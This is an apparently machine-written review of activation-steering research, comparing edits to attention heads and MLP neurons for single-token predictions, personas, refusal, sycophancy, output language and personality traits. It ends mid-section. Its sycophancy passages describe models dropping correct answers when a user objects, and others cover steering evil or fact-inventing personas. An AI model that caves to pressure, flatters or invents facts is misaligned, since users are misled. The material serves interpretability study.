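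Setting $\beta$ to 1 should make the correct token more likely than the wrong one, and setting it to −1 should do the reverse. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the activation is multiplied by 1.4 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 0.6 when $\beta$ is −1. The training objective rewards flipping the answer and penalises changes to unrelated tokens. It also penalises the size of the $\alpha$ values, which pushes most of them towards zero.

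Both tasks are simple choices between two tokens. In one, the prompt falsely states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, so the model has to choose between "Berlin" and "Paris". In the other, the model has to name the person who receives a book.

Scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what an activation already contains, so it is a useful test of where the relevant information is. It also needs very few parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, scaling uses 912 parameters, while adding a separate steering vector at each of the same places uses about 1.5 million.

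Across many training settings, scaling and steering vectors were about equally good at flipping the answer without disturbing other tokens. But in one comparison with identical settings, the vectors did much better. When Stoehr and colleagues applied the edits to new prompts about capitals, scaling missed a complete flip by an average of 1.57 points of logit difference, compared with 0.12 for the vectors.

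This experiment nearly tests the rule of thumb, because the same edit could change both attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small. Counting the $\alpha$ values that stayed large at each site would compare the two directly. The paper instead maps the values for individual prompts, and the maps show more about positions in the text than about kinds of sublayer. The names of the competing cities stand out, and changes at the last position are especially effective.

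Stoehr and colleagues also used importance scores from other methods as the $\alpha$ values. On an example prompt, the scores from activation patching flipped the answer, but the scores based on direct effects did not. So the component that writes the answer's direction most strongly is not necessarily the best one to scale.

A successful edit also doesn't rule out other places that would have worked. When Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on one prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, but their lengths varied less. It is therefore easier to determine where an edit needs to be strong than what it should add there.

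### Adding a missing subject through attention

Some prompts leave out a name that the model needs. "The largest coral reef system in the world" refers to the Great Barrier Reef, and a model that doesn't make the connection may fail to predict "Australia". Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, supplied the missing name by adding it to an attention output:

$$a' = a + \tau \sum_{t} u_t$$

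The sum runs over the tokens of the name, $u_t$ is each token's unembedding vector, and $\tau$ sets the strength. They tried every layer of two GPT-2 models and strengths from 1 to 15, then reported the best combination for each model and set of prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Answer's average probability before | Best average gain | Gain from common words instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Handwritten | 8.7% | 45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
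| GPT-2 Large | Handwritten | 15.7% | 68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | Generated from a database | 0.086% | 424% | −17.1% to 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | Generated from a database | 0.2% | 204% | 3.5% to 17.6% |

The gains are relative to the starting probability, so even after a 424% increase, a typical answer in that set would still have a probability well below 1%. The control with common words is more convincing, because unrelated words usually made the answer less likely, and even where they helped, the right name helped far more.

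An edit to an attention output can therefore improve a single-token prediction. Sakarvadia and colleagues chose attention because they believe that heads retrieve the missing information, but they didn't inject the same names into MLP outputs. Adding the same fixed vector to the MLP output of the same layer would differ only in that the layer's MLP couldn't respond to it, so the gains may depend more on the name than on where it was injected.

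### Information at the position and information elsewhere

The single-token cases differ mainly in whether the deciding information is already at the edited position when the edit takes place or still has to be brought there. For "has" and "have", an attention head has to bring it forward from a noun several words back. The same distinction matters for noise and recall in the small models of Chen, Bruna and Bietti.

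The better choice between MLP and attention activations can change from layer to layer. In the apple prompt, information about the fruit is missing from the last position in the early layers and present by about layer 26. Before then, an MLP at the last position receives no information that distinguishes an apple from a lemon. Afterwards, one MLP neuron can account for half of the logit difference. "MLP for single tokens" is therefore a reasonable description of the late layers, after attention has moved the information to the last position.

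This distinction matters more for patching than for steering. A patch can only transfer information that one of the two runs has at that site, whereas a steering vector can supply information the model has not retrieved. Ferrando and Costa-jussà produced a plural verb without a plural subject by adding the signal themselves. The main requirement was to add it before the neurons that respond to it.

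It also suggests comparing sites with two pairs of prompts, one that differs in the last token and one that differs in an earlier word, and patching the same layers in both. A single pair can favour attention or the MLP because of how it is built, as "poor" and "folder" did. A site that matters for only one of the two pairs probably matters because of where the prompts differ, not because of how small the behaviour is.

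### Choosing between words with similar meanings

Another neuron in GPT-2 Large is the closest of these cases to a choice between synonyms. Miller and Neo searched for tokens that one neuron matched much better than any other neuron did, and found a neuron for "though" in layer 28. Its activation predicted "though" less cleanly than neuron 892 predicted "an", because it also promotes "however".

A neuron like this may help to determine whether a contrasting word comes next, but it is a poor tool for choosing between the two words. If its activation is $n$ and its output direction is $w^{\text{out}}$, its direct effect on the choice is

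$$n\; w^{\text{out}} \cdot (u_{\text{though}} - u_{\text{however}})$$

If the neuron matches both words about equally well, turning it up would make both more likely but barely change their logit difference, because the two terms nearly cancel. To favor one synonym over another, an editor needs a direction that separates them, and the neuron that best matches either word may not provide it.

A patching test of the choice between "film" and "movie" could use two passages, one in British and one in American English, that end in the same few words. Those last words don't indicate the dialect, so the first large effects at the final position should come from attention outputs. Any MLP neurons that separate "film" from "movie" should matter only after that.

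## Steering whole responses: comparisons of sites

Several studies from 2026 steered whole-response behaviours, such as style and persona, through attention heads. Their success supports the second half of the rule only if comparable edits to MLP activations work less well, and only some of the experiments tested this.

### Scoring a head by a whole response

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extends activation patching from single tokens to long responses. The method starts with two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" The model answers both, giving an original response $r_o$ in prose and a contrasting response $r_c$ in verse, each up to about 128 tokens long.

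They made 50 such pairs for each of three behaviours. For refusal, one prompt asks how to plant a flower and the other how to plant a bomb. For sycophancy, both prompts ask for a critique of a haiku, but the user loves it in one and hates it in the other.

To score an attention head, they run the model on the prose prompt $p_o$ but replace the head's activation $z_o$ with its value $z_c$ from the verse prompt. The model doesn't write anything new at this stage. They only measure how likely it now finds the two saved responses:

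$$\text{IE} = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o,\, z_o \leftarrow z_c) \;-\; \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o,\, z_o \leftarrow z_c)$$

IE stands for indirect effect, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a whole response. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched value, but that value is the same for every head on a given pair of prompts, so leaving it out doesn't change how the heads rank.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

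$$\log \pi(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log \pi(r_t \mid p,\, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

If each response were one token long, the indirect effect would be the ordinary logit difference after patching. With 128 tokens, changes that are barely noticeable at any one token can add up. For example, a patch that raises the log-probability of every verse token by 0.02 and lowers that of every prose token by 0.02 increases the score by about 5.

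However, the model scores each token with the earlier part of the saved response in its context. By the second stanza, that context contains plenty of verse, and the model would presumably continue in verse with or without the patch. Much of the score may therefore come from the first line or two, which would make it more like a single-token measure than the response's length suggests.

Patching requires a separate run for each head. Attribution patching approximates all the scores at once by multiplying the gradient at each head by the difference between the head's two activations. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ranked heads a third way, by setting each head's output to zero instead of patching it.

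### How much the choice of heads mattered

The main baseline was inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models' answers more truthful. It joins each prompt to its response, records every head's activation at the last token, and trains a linear probe on each head. It then ranks the heads by how well their probes classify held-out examples. This ranking is correlational, unlike one based on patching.

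Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then steered the top-ranked heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They compared adding a difference-in-means vector, replacing the head's activation with its average on the contrasting prompts, and applying a small trained edit called ReFT. They tested each edit on twelve fractions of the heads, from 1% to all of them, and at ten strengths. A response counted as a success only if a second language model gave it the highest mark for the behaviour, for relevance and for fluency.

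| How they ranked the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting heads to zero | 0.26 |

These averages are low because they include edits too weak to have an effect and edits strong enough to ruin the text. With the best ranking, strength and share of heads (always below 10%), difference-in-means succeeded on at least 94% of prompts in eight of the nine combinations of model and behaviour, and on 64% in the ninth, refusal in SOLAR-10.7B. But these were the same 50 prompts used to find the heads and choose the settings. On new datasets, success rates were 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

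Patching also wasn't always the better way to choose heads. When the edit overwrote activations to make Qwen write verse, heads chosen by probes had an average success of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for those chosen by patching. With ReFT, a version of the new method significantly beat the probe or random baseline in only 44% of comparisons, compared with 94% with difference-in-means. A trained edit can probably compensate for a poor choice of heads.

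The haiku task was so easy that steering a random 3% of heads could succeed on every original prompt. If almost any group of heads can produce a behaviour, success with one group is weak evidence of where the model represents that behaviour.

For some models and behaviours, steering every head at once, with no extra scaling, worked about as well as steering a chosen few, though it sometimes made the responses less fluent or relevant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, steering the smallest sets of heads tended to lower scores the most, while a weak edit to all heads lowered them only a little. Editing fewer heads therefore does not necessarily harm performance less, perhaps because each head needs a stronger edit.

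The comparison between 0.40 and 0.34 only compares ways of choosing heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues assumed heads were the right unit because heads move information between tokens, and they tested no MLPs. The prompts also favour finding some important heads, because "prose" and "verse" occupy one early position and any difference between the two runs at later positions must have arrived through attention. MLPs at those later positions could still matter as much. For example, an attention head and an MLP neuron were both steps in the mechanism for "has" and "have".

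Adding fixed vectors to all the heads in a layer is equivalent to adding a single fixed vector to the attention output. The only difference from adding that vector to the MLP output is that it also changes the MLP's input, and so can change what the MLP outputs.

### Three heads that control a persona

Izawa and colleagues compared attention with other sites by steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, prone to inventing facts, humorous, passionate and defeatist. They computed difference-in-means vectors from system prompts that asked for the persona and prompts that asked for its opposite.

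They first tracked this vector's direction through the residual stream. It changed gradually, then abruptly after one attention sublayer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and hardly at all after that. Next they steered one sublayer output at a time, always with a coefficient of 2.5. Editing those same attention sublayers made the persona much stronger, except that for inventing facts in Qwen the strong effect came from the attention sublayer in layer 19. Editing MLP outputs had minimal effect in any layer.

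To find the heads responsible, they calculated a contribution score for each head $h$ in the layer:

$$s_h = \left(v_h\, W_O^h\right) \cdot v_{\text{attention output}}$$

Here $v_h$ is the difference-in-means vector for the head's inner activation. Once multiplied by $W_O^h$, the heads' vectors add up to $v_{\text{attention output}}$, so their scores add up to its squared length. For example, if that vector had length 10, the scores would total 100, and a head with a score of 30 would account for 30% of it. A head with a negative score partly cancels the contribution of the others.

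In each model, the same three heads stood out across the personas. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. The ranking was similar when they used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so these heads didn't stand out merely because their vectors were long.

The heads also matter without steering. The researchers gave Qwen a system prompt that asked for a persona, then set the high-scoring heads in three layers to zero, one layer after another. The persona weakened sharply, but the replies stayed coherent. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads to follow a request for a persona. But attention has to carry that request from the system prompt to the response. A persona learned through fine-tuning might depend on other parts of the network.

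### Persona strength and coherence at five sites

Izawa and colleagues compared sites by the trade-off between each reply's two grades, one for the persona and one for coherence. They tried a range of coefficients at each site. Let $t(c)$ be the highest persona grade at any setting whose coherence is at least $c$. The score for a site is the average of this value over an acceptable range of coherence:

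$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\, dc$$

The upper limit $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that every site can reach. Suppose it is 90, and one site has two settings, one with persona 60 and coherence 85 and the other with persona 20 and coherence 95. Then $t(c)$ for that site is 60 between 80 and 85 and 20 between 85 and 90, so its score is 40.

| Site | More humour, Qwen | More invented facts, Llama |
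|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Three heads plus heads with opposing vectors | 41.1 | 25.9 |

The three heads scored best in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered strengthening and suppressing each persona in both models. Three of the four exceptions were attempts to make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, where the residual stream after attention did better. Some of the heads' clearest advantages were in suppression. For suppressing invented facts in Llama, they scored 89.2 on a more conservative version of the score, compared with 47.2 for the attention output and 13.7 for the residual stream after the MLP.

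The paper's first site, "MLP Residual", is the residual stream after the MLP has added its output, not the MLP output alone. The vector extracted there therefore includes contributions from every earlier sublayer, and its score of 17.8 doesn't measure how well the MLP's own vector would do. The paper uses that vector only in the experiment that steered one sublayer at a time.

### Vector length and direction in the persona results

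Izawa and colleagues do not report scaling the vectors at different sites to the same length. This matters most in the single-sublayer experiment, where every edit used a coefficient of 2.5, so a longer vector made a larger edit. Short vectors could partly explain the minimal effect of editing MLP outputs.

Vector length is less of a problem for the trade-off scores, because coefficients ran from 0.5 to 10 for the larger sites and to 14 for the heads, and a longer vector reaches the same strength at a smaller coefficient. But the residual stream's vector combines many layers and could be much longer than the vector from three heads. If even the smallest coefficient, 0.5, made that edit too strong, the tests missed the best settings for the stream.

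The gain from 28.9 to 60.7 also has little to do with adding the vector at attention. Vectors added to three heads combine into one fixed vector in the attention output, so this edit enters the network at the same point as an edit to the whole attention output. The two edits differ in direction and length because the three-head vector leaves out what the other heads contribute. Izawa and colleagues suspected that vectors from larger sites include information unrelated to the persona. This result fits that explanation well and is a good reason to extract a persona vector from selected heads. Adding the three heads' combined vector to the same layer's MLP output instead would show whether attention is also the better place to add it.

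All five sites were in the same layer, which removes one possible source of differences. But the researchers chose the layer where the attention output worked best. For Llama, this was layer 14. Earlier work on persona vectors had recommended layer 16 for steering the residual stream, so the stream might have scored higher there.

Comparing three selected attention heads with a whole MLP output gives attention the benefit of selection as well as location. A fair comparison would set the heads against a small group of selected MLP neurons. Controlling personas through neurons is a separate line of research.

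In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, particular heads still had strong effects, but several attention layers worked, and in the Qwen model the best layer depended on the persona. Anyone steering a larger model would probably have to look for the right heads in more than one layer.

### Keeping a correct answer when the user objects

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between attention and MLP activations in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They studied how a model responds when it has answered a factual question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model often apologises and switches to a wrong answer. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that change in this way.

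In experiments with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, linear probes could tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies at every kind of site. In Gemma, the best probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP activations. Probes on attention heads were accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers.

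The researchers then steered each site along its probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Because $w$ is divided by its length, the size of the probe's weights doesn't affect the strength of the edit. In inference-time intervention, which uses the same formula, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $w$. A negative $\alpha$ should reduce sycophancy.

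| Edit | Sycophancy rate, Gemma | Sycophancy rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |

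In Llama, a random edit to the heads lowered the rate by 9 points, so part of the 27-point improvement may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The MLP's probe direction lowered the rate by 7 points, to 44.4%, but did no better than a random direction, which weakens the case for this particular MLP edit.

The Gemma result is weaker than it looks. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, the rate in Gemma fell from 35 of 86 initially correct answers to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the rate in Llama fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

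Heads also had an advantage in tuning. Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the strength of the edit, but they mostly steered the MLP and residual stream one layer at a time. In Llama, they tried steering several MLP layers at once, at a fixed strength of $\alpha = -10$. Accuracy after the user's objection was 37.2% without steering, 41.5% with one layer, 38.4% with two and 36.0% with four. But adding layers at the same strength also makes the total edit larger, so a fairer test would reduce the strength per layer as the number of layers grows.

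The poor result for the residual stream is hard to explain by the choice of site alone. The stream receives everything the heads write, so one could add a successful head edit directly to the stream, layer by layer. Either the probe's direction in the stream must have been a poor one to steer along, despite the probe's high accuracy, or editing a single layer must have been too little.

The choice of direction also seems to matter a great deal within attention heads. Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma's heads along a direction for truthfulness instead of one for sycophancy. Accuracy improved before and after the objection, but the model was just as likely to abandon a correct answer. The two directions shared only about a third of their 32 top-ranked heads.

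Steering heads helped less on other question sets. Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. For Llama on MMLU, steering and the system prompt were almost equally effective, at 58.8% and 58.3%.

### What the sycophancy heads attend to

When Gemma writes its second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the end of the dialogue, which contains the user's objection and the model's apology. The heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing the weight on the objection. Steering can't do this directly, because it adds a vector after the head has applied its attention weights. It changes what the head writes to the residual stream, and only later layers can attend differently as a result.

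Still, the attention patterns may explain why intervening on heads worked well. The objection is in an earlier message, and its influence has to reach the positions where the model writes its new answer. The choice between "has" and "have" depended on a head for the same reason. Heads may therefore matter for this kind of sycophancy because of where the objection is, rather than because the behaviour covers a whole response.

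The graded behaviour is also narrower than it seems. The model writes a free reply, but the grade depends only on whether the reply is factually correct, which a few words often decide. A reply can start with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and still count as non-sycophantic if it repeats the right answer. Haiku critiques and flattering personas, by contrast, involve the tone of the whole text. Although all three experiments are labelled "sycophancy", a site that works for one may not work for the others.

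### Making parallel responses different from one another

An even broader target is variety across several responses to the same prompt. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* introduces STARS for this purpose. The model writes the responses in parallel. At every token, STARS takes the joined outputs of all the attention heads in one layer and adds a different vector for each response, to make the responses differ more.

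Let the columns of $H$ be the $N$ activations and the columns of $V$ the vectors to add. STARS looks for the $V$ that minimises

$$-\log\det\!\left((H+V)^\top (H+V)\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\top V = \alpha I$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the edited activations span, so a smaller value of this expression means a larger volume. The constraint makes the added vectors equal in length and perpendicular to one another. The method is named after the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices that satisfy such a constraint.

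Suppose two responses both have the activation (2, 0, 0). The two identical vectors span no area. Adding (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other gives (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which span an area of 3. In practice, STARS takes one approximate step towards the best solution because a full search at every token would be too slow.

The edits can be larger than the activations they change. At the stronger setting, the length of each added vector is 0.71 times the largest singular value of $H$. When four responses have nearly identical activations, that singular value is about twice the length of one activation, so the added vector is about 1.4 times as long as the activation.

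The main experiments compared STARS with ordinary sampling at several temperatures (a higher temperature makes sampling more random). In one task, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 20 tests for each program in a set. At a temperature of 1.0, STARS raised the share of program lines run by at least one test from 60% to 91%. But it also raised the share of tests that ran without errors from 12% to 42%. More working tests would cover more of a program even if they were no more varied, so this result doesn't separate diversity from correctness.

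The effect is easier to measure on a task that asks for scientific ideas. With Qwen2.5-3B at a temperature of 0.2, the grade for the number and variety of ideas rose from 2.68 to 5.09 out of 10, while the grade for originality stayed at 6.04.

These gains show that editing attention activations can change a property of several whole responses. They are measured against unsteered sampling, so they aren't evidence for choosing attention over the MLP. The added vectors start as random directions perpendicular to the current activations, so the gains don't depend on finding a special feature in the heads.

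### Differences other than the site

The four studies differ in almost everything that could affect a comparison of sites.

| Study | Length of the edit | Units edited | Choice of layer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Ten strengths; only ReFT vectors normalised | 1–100% of heads | Heads from all layers | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Izawa and colleagues | A range of strengths, but lengths not matched between sites | Three heads, or one larger site | One layer, chosen for its attention output | GPT-4.1-mini |
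| Genadi and colleagues | Unit direction times a scale | Several heads, or mostly one MLP or residual layer | Chosen with the help of probes | GPT-4o, for most experiments |
| *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths* | Set relative to the activations | All heads in one layer | One preselected layer | Code execution, or GPT-4.1-mini |

The number of units may be the hardest of these to equalise. When ten heads in ten layers are edited, the earlier edits can change the outputs of the later heads, which can't happen when only one MLP output is edited. Matching the total length of the added vectors would help, but a vector added early passes through more layers than one added late. Comparing one attention output with one MLP output in the same layer avoids both problems, although it gives up the selectivity that made the three persona heads effective.

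The judges are another source of uncertainty. Izawa and colleagues found that human judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's in about 92% of comparisons, but each pair contained one reply graded above 80 and one graded between 10 and 30. This confirms that the judge can detect large differences, but gives less support to a small gap between sites, such as 29.6 against 28.9.

In Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' refusal task, the judge checked whether the steered reply expressed more hesitation than the original. A reply that expressed hesitation and then answered the question could therefore count as a refusal. This criterion affects every ranking method, but it may favour edits that change only the opening of a reply.

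All four studies edited attention heads. In the persona and sycophancy experiments, the model had to follow a signal in earlier text, which is where attention should be most useful. The results support editing heads when a system prompt or an earlier message determines the behaviour, and Llama's sycophancy results are the best evidence that a similar MLP edit can fail. The four studies give much less reason to think that attention is the best place to edit every broad behaviour.

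### Testing both sizes of behaviour in one model

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues end by inviting research on whether the best sites to steer are the same for single tokens and long responses. Their experiments, like the other three, don't vary the size of the behaviour while keeping the model and sites fixed.

If the rule holds, MLP edits in such an experiment should do better than attention edits on the single token and worse on the whole response.

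Sycophancy would be convenient to test because the model could respond to a user's objection either by choosing between two lettered answers or by writing a free reply, which a judge would grade for deference throughout. The question, objection and steering vectors could stay the same in both versions. If steering attention activations worked better than steering MLP activations in both, the position of the objection would explain that advantage better than the length of the reply.

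## Language, persona and stance controlled through MLP neurons

Researchers have changed the language, personality or social stance of complete replies by editing selected MLP neurons. These results are the strongest evidence against the rule of thumb that whole-response behaviours should be edited through attention. When Izawa and colleagues steered whole MLP outputs instead, the persona barely changed, which seems to favour the rule. But an MLP output combines thousands of neurons, and most of them probably have little to do with any one persona.

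### A neuron that fires on German

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron that distinguishes German from English text in Pythia 70M, one of the smallest Pythia models. For each neuron, they looked for the activation threshold that best separated the two languages. Neuron 669 in layer 3 separated them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97.

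Fixing the neuron at its average activation on English text raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10%, a large effect for a single neuron. Part of this effect is direct, because the neuron's output direction raises the scores of common German tokens and leaves those of common English tokens almost unchanged.

The rest comes through neurons in later layers that recognise and continue common German phrases, but only if the German neuron is active. The MLP formula shows how one neuron can act as a switch for another. Leaving aside normalisation, the German neuron adds

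$$n_{669}\;\left(w_{669}^{\text{out}} \cdot w_k^{\text{in}}\right)$$

to the input of a later neuron $k$. Suppose the later neuron has a fixed offset of −3, a particular phrase adds 2, and the German neuron adds another 2. The total is +1 in German text, so the neuron fires. In English text it is −1, and the neuron stays off. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this prevents mistakes when unrelated text resembles a German phrase. The word "die", for instance, is an article in German and a verb in English.

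Removing the German neuron's signal more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token German sequences. The researchers had selected these sequences because they depended on the neuron, so the figure doesn't apply to German phrases in general.

A neuron can identify German accurately without being useful to edit. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85, but removing most of them had no noticeable effect. Even neuron 669 could identify German long before the model relied on it. Removing it raised the loss by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100.

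This experiment shows that an MLP neuron can help a model predict German throughout a whole text. Quirke and colleagues only removed the neuron's signal, so the experiment doesn't show that switching the neuron on would make the model write in German.

### Switching the output language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, did switch neurons on. They fed Wikipedia text in seven languages to several models and recorded $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron's activation was above zero. They then measured how evenly the neuron's firing was spread across the languages:

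$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_l p_l}$$

A neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages has an entropy $H$ of about 1.95. One that fires on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of about 0.75. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they also fired often in at least one language.

In LLaMA-2 70B, this gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. About 7,000 were in the second layer, with another, smaller concentration in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that early layers convert different languages into a shared representation and late layers convert it back into the words of one language.

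Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the grade GPT-4 gave Chinese replies from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The neurons were less specific for related languages. The grade for Spanish replies fell from 3.51 to 2.01 without the Spanish neurons, but also to 2.29 without the French ones.

Some of these neurons may track a writing system more than a language. When the neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, one reply mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English phrases. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. The selection method can also miss relevant neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a neuron's activation can be above zero equally often in two languages but take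 clearly different values in each.

LLaMA-2 sometimes answers in English when the question is in another language. To correct this, Tang and colleagues raised the target language's neurons to their average activation in that language. The share of replies in the right language rose for all six languages they tested, with the largest increase for Indonesian, from 40% to 99%. Content grades stayed about the same or improved.

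In these tests the question was already in the target language, so the edit reinforced a cue in the prompt. A harder test is to make the model answer in a language that the prompt doesn't use. Tang and colleagues give one example of this. They switched off the Spanish neurons and switched on the Chinese ones, and the model answered a Spanish question in fluent Chinese, apart from the English word "Time" at the start. This shows that such an edit is possible, but a single example can't show how often it works.

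### Attention heads for the same property

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, found attention heads that also control the output language. They multiplied each head's output by a number $m$, normally 1, and calculated how the loss $L$ on text in one language would respond to a small change in $m$. A head's importance is the average of

$$\left|\,m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| \times \left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} < 0\right]$$

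where the bracket is 1 if strengthening the head would reduce the loss and 0 otherwise.

The heads selected for each language were its top 2%, excluding those important for every language. Switching off the Chinese heads in Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Chinese text from 8.7 to 14.1, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.9. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, also reports heads in this model that affect only English or only Hindi, though from a much smaller test.

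Liu and colleagues then dealt with the same problem of unwanted English in summaries by Mistral-7B. They switched off the 1% to 5% of attention heads most important for English. Three of their languages also appear in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

| Language | Right language, before and after switching neurons on (LLaMA-2 70B) | Right language, before and after switching English heads off (Mistral-7B) |
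|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81% → 93% | 67% → 100% |
| Vietnamese | 60% → 97% | 35% → 100% |
| Japanese | 79% → 100% | 99% → 100% |

Editing either site can therefore control the language of a whole response. The results in the table can't be used to rank the sites, because the models and tasks differ, and one edit strengthens the target language while the other weakens its competitor. Neither experiment's reported results show how a random edit of the same size would affect the output language.

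The language heads also affect which part of a prompt the model uses. Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that gave Alice one profession in one language and a different profession in another, then asked in English what her job was. Strengthening the heads for the first language, or switching off those for the second, made the model about 10 percentage points more likely to use the first description. As in the sycophancy experiments, the information that determines the answer is in earlier text, which favours editing attention activations.

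*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) concludes that attention does the language-specific work and that MLPs store facts independently of language. It patched activations between languages on multi-step reasoning questions and found that the MLP effects followed nearly the same curve across layers for all 20 language pairs, while the attention curves differed. But these curves measure how much each layer matters and give little information about what it writes. A late MLP that promoted French words in French and German words in German could produce the same curve for both.

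### Personality traits through thousands of neurons

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, used a similar method for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extroversion and neuroticism. For extroversion, they asked a model questions about everyday situations, first with a prompt describing an extrovert and then with one describing an introvert. For each neuron they calculated $\delta$, the share of generated tokens on which it fired in the first case minus the share in the second. They kept neurons with a difference of more than 10 percentage points.

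To make the model more extroverted, they changed each activation $n$ as follows:

$$n' = \begin{cases} n + \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\delta) & \text{for extrovert neurons} \\ \min(0,\, n) & \text{for introvert neurons} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{95}$ is the neuron's 95th-percentile activation, so each neuron gets a push suited to its usual range. The strength $\gamma$ was 1.4 in Llama-3-8B, and the function $f$ gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference:

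$$f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(|\delta| - 0.15)}}$$

If $a_{95}$ is 2, a neuron with a difference of 0.25 gets an extra 2.05, and one with a difference of 0.10 gets 1.06. Without this weighting, the traits were about as strong but the text was less fluent.

The comparison included a method that steers attention heads (PAS) and one that steers the residual stream (ActAdd). ChatGPT graded each trait and its opposite from 1 to 5, and the two grades added up to a score out of 10. Five people also ranked a sample of replies from most of the methods.

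| Method | What it changes | Average score | Average human rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality neurons | MLP neurons | 9.43 | 2.27 |
| PAS | Attention heads | 6.93 | 3.40 |
| ActAdd | Residual stream, one layer | 8.20 | – |
| One-adjective prompt | Prompt | 8.39 | 2.79 |
| Detailed prompt | Prompt | 9.43 | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 9.61 | 2.37 |

The attention method came last on both measures, the opposite of what the rule predicts. This shows that MLP edits can control broad traits, but it is much weaker evidence that the MLP is the better site. Deng and colleagues identified their neurons with 180,000 questions built for the purpose, whereas PAS chose its heads with probes trained on a standard personality questionnaire. The neuron edit also changed roughly 20,000 neurons per trait across many layers, while ActAdd changed one layer. Izawa and colleagues controlled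 personas in the same family of models with three Style Modulation Heads, which suggests that a better choice of heads would have narrowed the gap.

The neuron edit's advantage over prompts also varied. In Mistral-7B, a one-adjective prompt scored higher than the neuron edit on agreeableness (8.46 against 7.43) and conscientiousness. The neuron edit seemed useful for combining traits, however. When Deng and colleagues activated the neurons for extroversion and neuroticism together, the reply was both sociable and anxious, while their simple prompt for the same combination produced mainly extroversion.

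### One neuron for a guarded character

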